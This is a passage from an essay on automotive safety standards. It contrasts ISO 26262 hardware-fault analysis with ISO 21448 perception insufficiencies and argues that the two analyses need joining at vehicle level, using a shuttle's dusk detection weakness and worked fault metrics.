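The car industry separates malfunctions from poor performance more sharply. As Mohseni and colleagues explain, ISO 26262 covers unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts. It doesn't account for a component that works as built but fails to interpret its surroundings correctly.

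ISO 21448 covers that case. It calls the shortcoming a functional insufficiency, which may be a gap in the specification or a limit on performance. The circumstances that expose the insufficiency are called a triggering condition. The shuttle's inability to detect people at dusk is an insufficiency, and a pedestrian stepping out at dusk is the triggering condition. In effect, these are the standing weakness and the second event of the paired analysis.

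The earlier edition required developers to reduce both known and unknown unsafe situations until the remaining risk was acceptable. This requirement suits learned components well because it directs engineers to search for difficult scenes instead of broken parts.

The problem comes when an accident needs one of each. Suppose one team analyses the shuttle for malfunctions and another for insufficiencies.

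| Analysis | Problem it finds | What it assumes still works | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions | The radar goes blind without an alarm | The camera detector | The shuttle still stops |
| Insufficiencies | The detector misses pedestrians at dusk | The radar brake | The shuttle still stops |
| Both together | A blind radar at dusk | Nothing | Collision |

Each team may wrongly accept its own problem because it relies on the component that the other team has found unreliable. Teams can follow the standards without making this mistake, but it is easy to make when they keep separate worksheets.

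#### The effect on the latent-fault metric

The two ISO 26262 metrics count only random hardware faults, so a shuttle with the dusk weakness and one without it get the same scores if their electronics are identical.

The weakness can also change how an engineer should classify a hardware fault. Suppose the shuttle's safety-related hardware fails at 1,000 FIT in total. Radar faults that raise no alarm account for 50 FIT, and the other faults are either safe or detected. If the camera detector normally compensates for a failed radar, the radar faults are latent. The single-point fault metric is then 100 percent and the latent-fault metric is 95 percent, so the design meets the strictest target for each metric.

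Once the engineer takes the dusk weakness as given, a blind radar can cause a collision without a second hardware fault. The only other condition is a pedestrian at dusk, which is a traffic situation and not a fault. If the engineer therefore counts the 50 FIT as single-point faults, the single-point metric drops to 95 percent and misses its 99 percent target, even though the hardware is the same in both calculations.

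ISO/PAS 8800 may not close this gap. In a draft, ISO said it was adapting Parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI. It didn't list Part 5, which covers hardware and contains the two metrics. The published introduction refers only to "relevant clauses" of the series, so it doesn't show whether the final version adapts Part 5.

### Is the split a good idea?

The best reason for separating malfunctions from insufficiencies is that they need different remedies. A technician can replace a failed radar, but replacing the shuttle's computer with an identical one won't improve its detection of people at dusk. That requires changing the training data, the model or the conditions in which the shuttle runs. Inventing a failure rate for the dusk weakness would make the hardware metrics less meaningful without helping anyone correct the weakness.

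Khlaaf gives another reason, distinguishing safety from meeting a specification because a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its designers intended. This is a good argument for having ISO 21448, but engineers can accept it without keeping the results of the two analyses separate.

In 2017, Salay and colleagues instead recommended widening ISO 26262's definition of a hazard, which covered only harm from malfunctions, to include harm from complex interactions between people and the vehicle. For example, a driver might stop paying attention because the automation seems capable. They also thought ISO 26262's failure analysis already applies to learned components, which would put the dusk weakness in the same worksheet as the blind radar.

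Applying the rest of ISO 26262 would be harder. Salay and colleagues examined 75 software techniques in the standard, and Mohseni and colleagues report that about 40 percent of its software safety methods don't apply to machine learning. Some methods carry over easily, such as injecting faults by changing a network's weights, but others, such as a rule against using one variable name for several purposes, have no equivalent in a trained model. A single standard would still need separate methods for learned components, which weakens the case for merging everything into it.

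The boundary can also be hard to locate. ISO lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors as separate sources of risk. If the forklift's classifier labels a crouching worker "clear", the cause could be a gap in the photographs, a mistake in the training software or a faulty processor. The label is the same in each case, so neither team can be sure that the problem belongs to the other until someone finds the cause.

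ISO 21448 also leaves a gap in scope because it applies only where safety depends on a system's awareness of its surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, which falls outside that scope. A standing weakness in that controller might be neither a malfunction nor an insufficiency covered by ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 improves on this by covering the controller.

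The split is useful for finding problems and choosing remedies, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that decision depends on combinations of problems, which can include one from each side.

The engineers responsible for the whole vehicle are well placed to join the two analyses. ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis to them, and ISO/PAS 8800 includes a clause on how work on the AI should interact with system-level safety. For each named weakness, the team studying insufficiencies could give these engineers the triggering condition, an estimate of how often it occurs, and a list of the components that would have to prevent harm. The vehicle engineers could then mark the detector as failed in their fault tree and check how long a fault in each of those components can stay hidden.
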